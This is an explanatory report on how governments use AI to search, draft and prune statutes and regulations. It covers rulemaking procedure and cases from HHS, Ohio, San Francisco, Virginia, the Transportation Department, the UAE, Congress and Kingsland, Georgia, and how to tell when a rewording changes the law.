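# Using AI to draft and prune law and regulation, and the risk of hidden policy change

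## How statutes and regulations are made, compiled and repealed

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to find rules that could be repealed, rewrite old provisions in cleaner language and draft new ones. Much of this work is called cleanup, meaning changes to the form of the law but not its content. But a cleanup can also change what the law requires, and the people who approve it may never learn of the change. An unannounced change like this is a hidden policy change, whether or not anyone intended it. The problem is much older than computers, because any large body of law needs tidying periodically, and a person who rewrites a thousand provisions will probably get some of them wrong.

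### Statutes and regulations

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, a bill normally becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it. A regulation, also called a rule, is a binding requirement that a government agency issues under power granted by a statute. The agency may not exceed that power, but a regulation within it binds the public with the same force as a statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains. For example, Congress might direct the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit emissions from steel plants and let the agency set the limits and deadlines.

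Different people write statutes and regulations. Members of the House of Representatives take their policy ideas to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan attorneys turn them into statutory language in confidence. The office had about 50 attorneys in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Office of Legislative Counsel*. Agencies draft their own regulations, with subject specialists and agency lawyers working on the same text.

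### Why law piles up

Congress changes an old statute by passing a new one with instructions for editing it, such as striking words, inserting others or adding a paragraph at the end. Each new statute gets a number and its own printing, and at the end of a session the printer binds that session's statutes, in order of enactment, into a series called the Statutes at Large. Nobody updates either version when a later statute amends the text. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) uses the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 as its example. Later statutes added two subparagraphs to the list in section 102(a)(1), but the 1993 printing shows neither. A reader who wants the current text has to find the later acts and apply their instructions, or rely on someone who has already done so.

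In *Form and Accessibility of the Law Applicable in Wales* (2016), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, distinguishes two ways to amend legislation. A textual amendment inserts or deletes words. A non-textual amendment leaves the words unchanged but alters how they are read, for instance by providing that "the Secretary of State" in a given act now means the Welsh Ministers. Non-textual amendments are harder for readers because the original text still looks complete. The Commission estimated that about 250,000 statutes and regulations were in force across the United Kingdom, and many of the regulations do little except amend other legislation.

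All this makes the law harder to work with. Policy officials told the Law Commission that sentencing law had become so confused that they could not always predict what a proposed change would do. Reforming election rules took an act of Parliament plus amendments to more than a dozen instruments. Research by the National Archives, which publishes UK legislation online, found that even among lawyers, a surprising number assumed that whatever they read on screen was current and in force.

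In *Positive Law Codification*, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which compiles US federal statutes for the House, lists defects in those statutes. Provisions with expiry dates stay in the books after they expire, some laws duplicate or contradict each other, and some cross-references are defective. Repeated amendment has produced section numbers such as 42 U.S.C. 300ff-111. In Britain, the law commissions proposed repealing more than 200 obsolete laws, Scottish Legal News reported in *Bringing the statute book up to date*. These included part of a statute of 1267 and a 1979 act providing for referendums on assemblies in Scotland and Wales.

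Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every new one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) treats this order as the most direct part of the administration's deregulatory agenda. Such an order gives an agency a political reason to look for rules to delete, even where nobody has complained of confusion.

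### Consolidation, codification, revision and repeal

Cleanup covers several operations with different risks. Consolidation brings scattered enactments on one subject into a single text, so users can look up one act instead of several. The Scottish Law Commission's *Consolidation of statutes* states, "Consolidation does not change the law." The work is slow and requires skill. The Law Commission was responsible for 220 consolidation acts between 1965 and 2006 but only two in the following decade, a drop it attributed to reduced funding.

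Codification arranges laws by subject in a code. The main American example is the United States Code, which sorts most permanent federal statutes of general application into 54 subject titles.

Law revision goes further and rewrites the wording itself. The reviser modernizes the language, drops obsolete provisions and resolves contradictions. Congress gave the Office of the Law Revision Counsel this job in 1974. The office must restate the law in line with the policy of the original enactments, but it must also remove "imperfections both of substance and of form". A reviser who reconciles two conflicting provisions has to pick a reading, and that choice may determine who owes a duty to whom. The office maintains that its restatements leave meaning and effect unchanged. To achieve this, it consults agencies, congressional committees and outside experts until they reach a consensus on the doubtful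 provisions, which is a large part of why each title takes so long.

Repeal ends a provision's legal force. Repealing a provision that no longer has any practical effect changes nothing for anyone, but repealing one that still has an effect is a policy decision, even if the text looks obsolete. Most consolidations and revisions also involve repeal, because the new text has to replace the old.

### Codes that are law and codes that are evidence of law

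The US Code contains two kinds of title. Some, such as Title 42 on public health and welfare, are editorial compilations. Congress enacted the Social Security Act, the Public Health Service Act and many other statutes separately, and editors arranged them under Title 42, but Congress has never enacted the title itself. Others are what lawyers call "positive law" titles, which Congress has enacted as statutes in their entirety. Congress enacted Title 10, on the armed forces, in this way in 1956.

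Whether Congress has enacted a title of the U.S. Code into law matters when the wording is in dispute. Under section 204 of title 1, an unenacted title is only prima facie evidence of the law, meaning that a court accepts it until somebody shows that the underlying statute reads differently. The text in the Statutes at Large then prevails. An enacted title is legal evidence of the law, and there is normally no earlier statute still in force to check it against, because Congress repealed the source statutes when it enacted the title.

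Title 42 of the U.S. Code is a reference work, so if an editor drops a word from it, a lawyer can prove the mistake with the original statute. But if the word is missing from a bill that Congress passes to enact a new title, the shortened sentence becomes the statute. Correcting it then takes another act of Congress, or a court willing to read the statute as if the word were still there. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel prepares follow-up bills partly to fix such errors.

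Congress enacted a code in 1874, the Revised Statutes, that turned out to contain numerous errors, so when it approved the first US Code in 1926 it left the underlying statutes in force. Since 1947 it has been enacting the Code into positive law one title at a time. So far 27 of the 54 titles are positive law, but they make up only about a quarter of the Code, according to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Positive Law Codification* (2026).

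### How an agency makes or repeals a rule

Federal regulations follow a different path, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lays down in outline. Lawyers call it notice-and-comment rulemaking.

The agency first identifies its authority in a statute and drafts a proposal. If the draft is "significant" because of its economic effects or the policy issues it raises, the agency sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews regulations for the president. Review usually takes up to 90 days, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Regulators historically independent of the president must now submit drafts too, under the Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). Review of repeals has become shorter under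 an October 2025 memo, which allows 28 days for deregulatory actions and at most 14 for rules that are "facially unlawful", according to E&E News's *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. A large deletion may therefore get less White House scrutiny than a large new rule.

The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice opens with a preamble that explains the proposal and cites the legal authority for it. The full text of the amendments usually follows, but the agency may describe them in narrative form instead, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

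Anyone may comment on the proposal. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days, and longer for complex rules. The agency must weigh the arguments and evidence in the comments and may not decide by counting them. It can revise the proposal, drop it, or publish a further proposal if the changes are major. A significant rule goes back to OIRA before final publication.

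The final rule has its own preamble, which gives the agency's reasons and its answers to the main criticisms, followed by instructions for amending the Code of Federal Regulations, the subject-by-subject collection of rules in force. It generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a "major" rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Congress can reject it by passing a resolution of disapproval, subject to the president's veto. People affected by the rule can challenge it in court, and a judge who finds that the agency broke the procedure can set it aside.

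Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one, because the Act defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing rules. An agency that wants to delete even one sentence must in principle propose the deletion and invite comment on it.

### Direct final rules and interim final rules

The most important exception for cleanup is "good cause", which lets an agency skip the proposal and the comment period if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies use "unnecessary" for technical corrections and for rules where comments are unlikely to change anything, such as those whose content a statute has already fixed, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

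Agencies that expect no objection often use a direct final rule. The agency publishes the finished rule with a future effective date and asks for comments. If no significant adverse comment arrives, the rule takes effect without a further decision. If one does, the agency withdraws the rule and either starts again with an ordinary proposal or gives up. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, recommends a comment period of at least 30 days in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024). ACUS would treat a comment as significant and adverse only if it explains why the rule is inappropriate, or why it would be ineffective or unacceptable without a change.

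An analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found roughly 100 to 300 direct final rules a year between 1995 and 2016. GAO identified only 12 major ones between January 2013 and January 2025, 11 of which were energy standards under a special statute. The agencies reported no adverse comments on any of the 12.

The procedure works well for real corrections, but its safeguard depends on an outsider reading the amendment closely enough to object. If the notice describes a change as technical and nobody compares the old and new wording, the rule takes effect just as a harmless one would.

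An interim final rule takes effect at once, usually on the ground that waiting would be impracticable or harmful, and the agency takes public comments afterwards. The agency should then issue a second final rule that answers them, but often does not. In one count cited by the Congressional Research Service, no superseding rule followed in 69% of cases under President Obama and 82% in the first Trump administration.

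Court review may also come too late to matter. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to delay compliance deadlines for iron and steel plants, and in December it issued a final version. A federal appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, report that the court reasoned that even if the agency had lacked good cause, the later rule left no meaningful relief to give. The delay had taken effect without prior comment, and the court never ruled on whether that was lawful.

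Hart-Curran and Kranz also cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of final rules between January 20 and July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment. That share is not obviously unusual. GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010 were 35% of major rules and 44% of the rest, though the methods may differ. One justification for skipping it looks newer. Since early 2025 the White House has pressed agencies to treat notice and comment as unnecessary whenever they conclude that one of their own rules is unlawful, though few agencies have relied on that theory so far.

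### How a language model edits a document

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces or edits text in response to instructions. It takes in the document and the request together, then generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, each depending on everything before it. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes using AI in rulemaking, likens this to predictive text on a phone. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly well but is a poor guide to what current models can do. When a person fixes a cross-reference in a word processor, every other character stays as it was. A model that has to return the whole corrected section generates all of it again, including the sentences it should only copy. It may copy them perfectly, but generation alone does not guarantee this. For example, it might replace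 "includes" with "means" in a definition it was not asked to edit, which, under the conventions of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, turns an open list into a closed one. Some tools reduce this risk by having the model produce only a list of replacements, which ordinary software then applies to the old text. Wording outside the listed passages stays the same, although a replacement can still change more than the instruction asked for.

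## Where governments use AI to draft and cut law

The best-documented government uses of AI on legal text are searches. Software scans a large legal code and lists provisions that look outdated, duplicated or unauthorized, and officials decide what to do with them. A search alone changes nobody's rights, but officials who trust the list too readily may repeal a provision that still matters. The risk grows when a model also drafts the new text, and some agencies, congressional staffers and city officials now use models this way.

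### The US health department's cleanup rule

In November 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule correcting small errors in 46 parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. HHS's *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020) describes how text-analysis software, which predated ChatGPT, highlighted "candidate" provisions and the department's subject specialists checked them. The rule fixed nearly 100 citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020).

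Most of the edits look routine. Several health program rules still cited poverty guidelines from the Community Services Administration, under a regulation that no longer existed, so HHS changed them to cite its own current guidelines. It also deleted a reference to a lowfat cottage cheese standard that had been defunct since 1996.

HHS used the good cause exception to skip the proposal and the comment period, saying the changes would have "no substantive impact". It also classed the rule as not significant, so the Office of Management and Budget did not review it. The department's own staff were therefore the only check before publication.

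At least one edit deserved a second look. In the rules for the long-term care ombudsman program, HHS replaced two references to paragraph (b)(5) of another section with references to paragraphs (b)(5) through (8). HHS said the regulations had moved to a new part of the code, which explains the new section number but not the three extra paragraphs. The original drafters may have intended the wider reference, and a person probably chose it, since the software was used to flag bad citations. But the edit was labeled "Correct Reference", and a reader who trusted that label would have had no reason to check it.

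HHS also used an AI analysis to argue for a much broader rule requiring periodic review of its regulations. The analysis found that 85% of the department's pre-1990 regulations had never been edited, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS releases final rule requiring once-a-decade regulatory reviews*. That is a reason to review old rules, but an old, unedited rule can still be useful.

### Ohio's administrative code

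Ohio started a far larger review in 2020 under its Common Sense Initiative, which Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, oversaw. The state planned to spend up to $1.2 million, the Galion Inquirer reported. Staff loaded the state's regulations into RegExplorer, a tool from the consultancy Deloitte, and used it to identify outdated and duplicative sections, according to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024). At the launch, WOSU (2020) reported that the software would sort the text and staff would then decide what was redundant.

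Ohio's administrative code had about 17.4 million words. In January 2023 the governor's administration proposed eliminating a third of it, according to WYSO's *Proposal would eliminate one-third of Ohio's code for rules and regulations* (2023). By the end of that year, Husted's office credited the AI-aided analysis with removing 2.2 million words. A year later, Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024) still put the total at only "more than two million."

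The larger figure of 5 million words was a target. In March 2025 Senator Husted's office (2025) described the state as "on the road" to it. By then Husted had moved to the US Senate and introduced a bill to apply the same approach to federal regulations and create a faster procedure for repealing them.

AI and a 2022 state law both contributed to the cuts, and the law would have required agencies to cut regulations even without AI. It ordered them to reduce regulations by 30% within three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024), a commentary that favors the program.

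Ohio's measures of success also reveal little about legal effect. Section 121.95 of the Ohio Revised Code (2024) has agencies identify restrictions by looking for words such as "shall", "must" and "may not". A count of these words, or of all words, does not show whether a deletion removed a duplicate or a safeguard. Husted (2025) wrote that the project used AI "to unlock substantive regulatory reform", so the aim was never only to tidy the code. That is a legitimate goal for an elected official, but it means the state may have cut some of the 2.2 million words because it no longer wanted the rules they contained.

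### San Francisco's list of required reports

The most careful published work comes from Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to find every provision on a given subject in an entire legal code. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary search does this badly. Keyword searches miss provisions that use different words. Language models handle varied wording better, but a single subsection may be half a sentence whose meaning depends on a definition hundreds of pages away.

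STARA first splits the code into its smallest numbered units, then groups or divides them into passages of around 1,000 words. It attaches context to each passage: its place in the code, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later provisos that modify it. For example, section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of Chapter 41, so STARA attaches those definitions wherever the terms appear in the chapter. A broad keyword filter then selects several thousand candidates. Finally, a language model uses the researcher's criteria to mark each one as relevant or not, and extracts details.

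The researchers tested the tool against three lists compiled by people. It reproduced them closely and added many entries, including 5,365 duties to report to Congress and 514 federal criminal provisions, which lengthened the earlier list of crimes by about a third. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes STARA's recall (the share of relevant provisions it finds) as near-perfect on such tasks, and its precision (the share of its findings that are relevant) as high. But those results came from searching one code at a time, and the tool had not yet been tested on a survey of all fifty states. Some of the added entries may also be wrong, since Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* warns users about false positives and tells them to check important items against the statutes.

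The San Francisco project began when a city department wanted to know which of its reporting rules were outdated or duplicated, according to Apolitical's *STARA how San Francisco used AI to clean up its municipal code*. The City Attorney's Office extended the question to the whole city. The AI tool, STARA, searched nearly 16 million words of codes and resolutions and listed 528 reports that local law required.

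City lawyers then asked each department which reports still served a purpose. *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025) reports that the city could amend 488 of the 528 requirements by ordinance. Most of the other 40 were in the city charter, came from ballot measures or were already being revised. The office proposed deleting 140 requirements and modifying 34, together 36% of those the city could amend. The proposed deletions included a report every two years on sidewalk newspaper racks, all of which the city had already removed.

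City Attorney David Chiu introduced the ordinance in June 2025. It ran to 351 pages (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*). That is a lot for a city legislature to read, though a list of deletions is much easier to check than the same number of pages of rewritten text. The project is a good model because the city used software for the factual task of finding where the law requires a report, and left people to decide the policy question of whether anyone still needs it. The city also presented the ordinance openly as a set of deletions, with reasons.

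### Virginia and Vulcan Technologies

In July 2025 Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin issued Executive Order 51, which launched an AI review of every state regulation and guidance document. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) lists the tool's tasks: flag regulations that contradict a statute, identify redundancies and highlight language that agencies could streamline.

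The startup Vulcan Technologies supplied the tool under a $150,000 contract for a pilot from May 1 to August 1, 2025, according to Reason's *Virginia Is Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*. Vulcan gathered regulations, statutes and court decisions into one database. AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, then matched every regulatory provision to the law behind it. They separated provisions that a statute expressly requires from those an agency had chosen to adopt under a general power. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations*, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, gave the example of an agency that charges a $300 fine because of a since-repealed provision, although the statute sets the fine at $200.

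Virginia made most of its cuts without this tool. By July 2025, agencies had streamlined 26.8% of their regulatory requirements and removed 47.9% of the words in their guidance documents. Jonathan Wolfson, a Vulcan adviser, told Reason that the state had gone through its code line by line before the pilot. The state announced the 26.8% figure while the pilot was running, so the software may have helped a little at the end. But the governor's office presented AI as the next stage.

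*ORM Achievements*, a later report from Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management, gives higher totals, with requirements cut by over 35.7% (more than 119,000 in all) and guidance words by over 49.2%. It does not say how much of this came from AI. Three days before the order, Youngkin had said the state was on track for 33%, so a large part of the increase would probably have happened without the order.

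Jones told Reason that the tool was "neutral", an "administrative lawyer in a box". That may be a fair description for the $200 fine, but whether a statute requires a regulation or merely permits it is often a disputed legal question, and the answer determines which rules an agency feels free to delete. A tool that interprets statutes narrowly will produce a longer list of rules to consider deleting. Virginia's experience shows that a state can run such a review cheaply, but the review's accuracy is unclear because neither Vulcan nor the state has published an error rate comparable to those from RegLab's tests.

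Beyond the pilot, the order also requires agencies to use AI in periodic reviews after December 31, 2025, to consider how they could cut excess words from a regulation while achieving the same "purpose and goals". This is a looser standard than keeping the same legal effect, because two versions of a safety rule can share a goal and still require different inspections.

### Why supporters want AI to review law

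Supporters start from the fact that nobody knows everything the law contains. In 1982 the US Justice Department began counting federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers had only a rough figure of 3,000. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor, had Columbia students search the US Code for provisions that discriminated by sex. They used 59 keywords and called the result extensive but not exhaustive. If an expert team can't produce a complete list even with years to spend, a legislature will struggle to find every obsolete provision of the type it wants to repeal. Speaking about Ohio's code, Husted told the Statehouse News Bureau that "nobody can possibly digest all of this".

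They also argue that leaving old law in place does harm. Surani and colleagues recount a report on the Social Security Administration's printing operations that took 95 employees more than four months. Their research found that federal agencies never file most of the reports they are supposed to make public. Old provisions can also harm people who obey them. San Francisco's code still requires workers on public works contracts to be citizens, which probably violates federal law, and requires anyone under 21 to have a parent's written consent for a library card.

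Lower costs make more reviews feasible. According to NVIDIA, a chipmaker that benefits when people use more AI, one research task took two people between 8 and 13.5 hours and cost $3,000, while STARA did it in 20 minutes for about 86 cents. Chiu said San Francisco would probably never have undertaken its review without the tool. The key point in the supporters' favor seems to me to be that, for many codes, the realistic alternative to an AI review is no review rather than a careful human one.

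Jones adds a democratic argument. He told Route Fifty that voters elect leaders to carry out an agenda, and that agencies, consultants and lawyers then delay it. Agencies have reasons to accumulate rules, since more rules justify more staff and money. Software that shows elected officials which rules the legislature never required gives them more control.

These arguments are strong for using AI to search the law and weaker for using it to delete provisions. The people Jones regards as obstacles include those most likely to know why an odd provision exists. Surani and colleagues, though enthusiasts, say that consulting San Francisco's departments kept important reports in place. They also warn that off-the-shelf AI systems are bound to cause serious problems in this work. The democratic argument also depends on disclosure. An official with a mandate to deregulate can publicly defend repealing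 a rule, but the mandate does not cover a repeal that voters and legislators believe is housekeeping.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, has a tool called SweetREX that helps federal agencies pick out rules to repeal. Route Fifty reported that South Carolina DOGE, a political action committee, announced a tool that would compare the state's regulations with its statutes and rewrite in plain English any regulations that don't match.

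### The Transportation Department's plan for Gemini

The US Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write regulations as well as review them. ProPublica described the plan in January 2026, drawing on internal records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, the department had demonstrated a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to more than 100 people, including division heads and senior attorneys.

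One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later set a goal of going from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect or even very good.

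The 80–90% figure was a sales pitch, and ProPublica's account gives no measurement to support it. In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed its keywords into Gemini, which returned a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. If so, Gemini had explained the rule but left out its text, the only part that would be legally binding.

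The presenter reportedly called most preamble text "word salad". Preambles are long and repetitive, but the public relies on them to understand rule changes. If a model writes both the amendment and the preamble, and staff only proofread, the preamble may explain the amendment fluently without mentioning an error in it.

There is a reasonable case for the plan. Complex rules can take years to complete, and delaying a safety rule can lead to deaths, just as a mistake can. Much of the paperwork follows a standard pattern. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it would make sense to try the tools, but with a lot of skepticism. Researchers who follow the subject thought AI could save time as a supervised research assistant.

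Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, was harsher and compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". Current models can do much better than that comparison suggests. The more lasting worry is who will check the drafts. The department was planning to rely more on reviewers just as it had fewer of them, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since the start of Trump's second term.

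A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule. The rule was unpublished at the time, so outsiders could not judge how good the draft was or how much of it people rewrote. Officials elsewhere in the administration doubted Zerzan's description of the department as the "point of the spear", and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

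### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan outside the United States. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a system that would link federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, monitor the laws' effects, and recommend amendments. The government expected the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office is to run the program.

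The 70% figure was a forecast made at launch. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the government presented a white paper written by staff from the Cabinet's secretariat, the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC. The paper describes a "digital twin", a live, searchable copy of the country's laws, regulations and case law. Officials could use it to find gaps and conflicts, or to ask how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains that AI would also draft new legislation for review, within limits that people set.

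The white paper describes better safeguards than the Transportation Department's. It prioritizes "legislative coherence and clarity" over speed and keeps an authorized person in charge of each critical decision. So far, these are only principles in a vision document. The 70% claim would be informative if the government published how long particular laws took before and after it began using AI, and how often it had to correct them.

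A working system of this kind could help expose hidden policy changes by showing which other provisions depend on the words an official wants to edit. It could also make changes more frequent. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects businesses to face faster regulatory changes. That would give outsiders less time to compare each new version with the last.

### AI-drafted bills in Congress

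AI drafting in Congress has spread from the bottom up. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written, and said so publicly (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). By August 2026, four congressional staffers had told Politico that AI use in drafting was becoming routine in the House, and one added that people who use it tend not to say so. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarizes Politico's report, which drew on eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the House Office of the Legislative Counsel.

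More of the requests that reach the office now come with a bill drafted by ChatGPT or Claude that looks finished, and some of these drafts come from outside groups. One person who has advised the office said that its attorneys spend more time repairing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch. This is one person's impression, and nobody has published timings, but it is plausible because an attorney who is given a polished draft instead of a member's idea has to work out which of the draft's choices were intended.

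Politico's sources described small errors with large effects. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that models struggle to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states may shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a program. Other sources mentioned wrong citations to existing statutes. These are anecdotes about drafts of unknown age and origin. Controlled tests of models give a better idea of how often such errors occur.

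Several news reports paired this story with a 72% rise in requests to the office. That figure is correct but covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) gives 5,623 requests for that period, up from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier, and does not attribute the increase to AI. Demand had also been growing for years. The number of bills introduced in the House rose from 6,536 in the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, to 10,564 in the 118th.

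Burke's March 2026 testimony covers a longer period and shows a much smaller increase. The office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, up 5.7% from 21,979 in the same period of the previous one. If both sets of figures count the same kinds of request, the office received about 6% fewer requests after the first 60 days than it did in the same part of the previous Congress. A sustained surge in AI-written bills would not produce that pattern. AI may still have made each request harder to handle, and Burke wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", but the 72% figure is not evidence that AI has increased the workload.

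To save time, the office also created what Burke called its first "formatting only" track, a less noticed change that may matter more. Clients with a finished text can have it formatted without any legal review. This is sensible when an experienced committee lawyer wrote the text, but it also means that an AI draft could be introduced in the official style of a House bill without any attorney in the office having considered what it does.

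Congressional aides who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, according to Politico's sources, as reported in Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. This may make them less able to catch the problem themselves, because an aide who hasn't worked through a definition is less likely to notice when it changes.

In June 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism after chatbot text appeared in material for an amendment to the annual defense bill. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Luna had used Claude for the bill's language, but Luna said that it had only produced a summary. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* reports that Luna deleted an earlier post that seemed to confirm the chatbot's use in editing a bill. Even a summary matters, because many members rely on summaries when they vote.

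The Next Web noted that no bill either chamber has voted on is known to have been written entirely by AI. The evidence concerns drafts that arrive at the office and provides little information about the statutes Congress passes, some of which probably include undisclosed AI-written passages.

Legislators who openly use AI tools give practical reasons. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue that she and many colleagues have neither offices nor paid staff. Priestley uses language models to summarize bills, compare other states' laws and test revisions, then has another person check the results. One such search led Priestley to a California privacy law and a bill based on it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI "might be an improvement on some of them". Calo also worried that models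 trained on existing laws would reproduce old drafting habits. Priestley's main fear was that a lobbyist's AI-written amendment could reach a committee chair and pass without a lawyer reading it.

### Kingsland's data center ordinance

The clearest view of AI drafting from start to finish comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In the fall of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions used to help write laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a few sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, provided an entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions, which Hsieh analyzed in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

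On December 23, 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data center rules that DeKalb, another Georgia county, had been considering, and asked it to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the final document, including its standards for water and noise. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3–0. Before the vote, one member praised it but admitted not knowing who had put it together.

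Kingsland's data center ordinance referred to a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, adds that the city's water superintendent did not recognize one of the ordinance's water fees and called another a mistake. Adapting another county's rules invites such errors because districts and fees differ from place to place. The superintendent could have caught the fee errors in a few minutes if somebody had asked before the vote.

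Wilkins reports that the city had also failed to hold a public hearing that state law required. When residents complained, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword a reply "without sound like we broke the law". The council later rescinded the ordinance.

Kingsland adopted an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT produced it from a single prompt, changing only the contact details, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. The council did not know that AI had written the drafts, and the city has no documented policy on using AI.

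Spell had understandable reasons for using ChatGPT. The city has a small staff, and its manager often does work that would elsewhere fall to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. Using ChatGPT for some of that work left more time to supervise construction projects. A small city's alternative to a chatbot's draft might be a hasty copy of another county's ordinance, with many of the same mistakes.

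Kingsland is probably not typical. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that chat logs from cities in Washington State were mostly mundane, with staff debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. But undisclosed drafting is hard to count, because a city that refuses a records request can't be distinguished from one with nothing to disclose. According to Transformer, Porto Alegre, in Brazil, enacted one of the first known AI-generated ordinances in 2023, and few officials anywhere have volunteered that AI helped write a law they adopted.

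## When a change of wording is a change of law

Whether a person or a model wrote the new text, someone has to compare its legal effect with that of the old text to tell whether the law has changed.

### The equivalence test

The old and new texts of a law are equivalent if they give the same result in every possible set of facts. A result is anything the law decides, such as who owes a duty, who qualifies for a benefit, what the penalty is or which steps an official has to follow. If the results differ in even one case, however rare, the edit is a substantive change, whatever the editor intended.

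Many provisions have more than one reasonable reading. A rewrite of such a provision is equivalent to the original only if it leaves the same readings open. If it rules some of them out, people who could have won by arguing for those readings now lose. The law has then changed, even if the editor picked the better reading.

The length of a prison sentence can depend on how a court reads the word "and", as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Federal law lets judges go below a mandatory minimum sentence for some drug offenders. One condition is that the defendant "does not have" (A) more than 4 criminal history points, (B) a prior 3-point offense, and (C) a prior 2-point violent offense. Mark Pulsifer, who faced at least 15 years, had two 3-point offenses but no 2-point violent one. He argued that a defendant was disqualified only if he had all three, while the government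 argued that any one was enough. The Court found both readings grammatically possible. Before it ruled, four federal appeals courts had sided with the government and three with defendants.

Suppose an editor in 2023 had tidied the provision to say that the defendant must have "none of the following". The new version would have been clearer, but it would have denied some defendants in three circuits (the regions those appeals courts cover) the chance of a shorter sentence. The same edit today would change nothing, because the Supreme Court has since adopted the government's reading. Whether an edit is substantive therefore depends on the state of the law when the edit takes effect.

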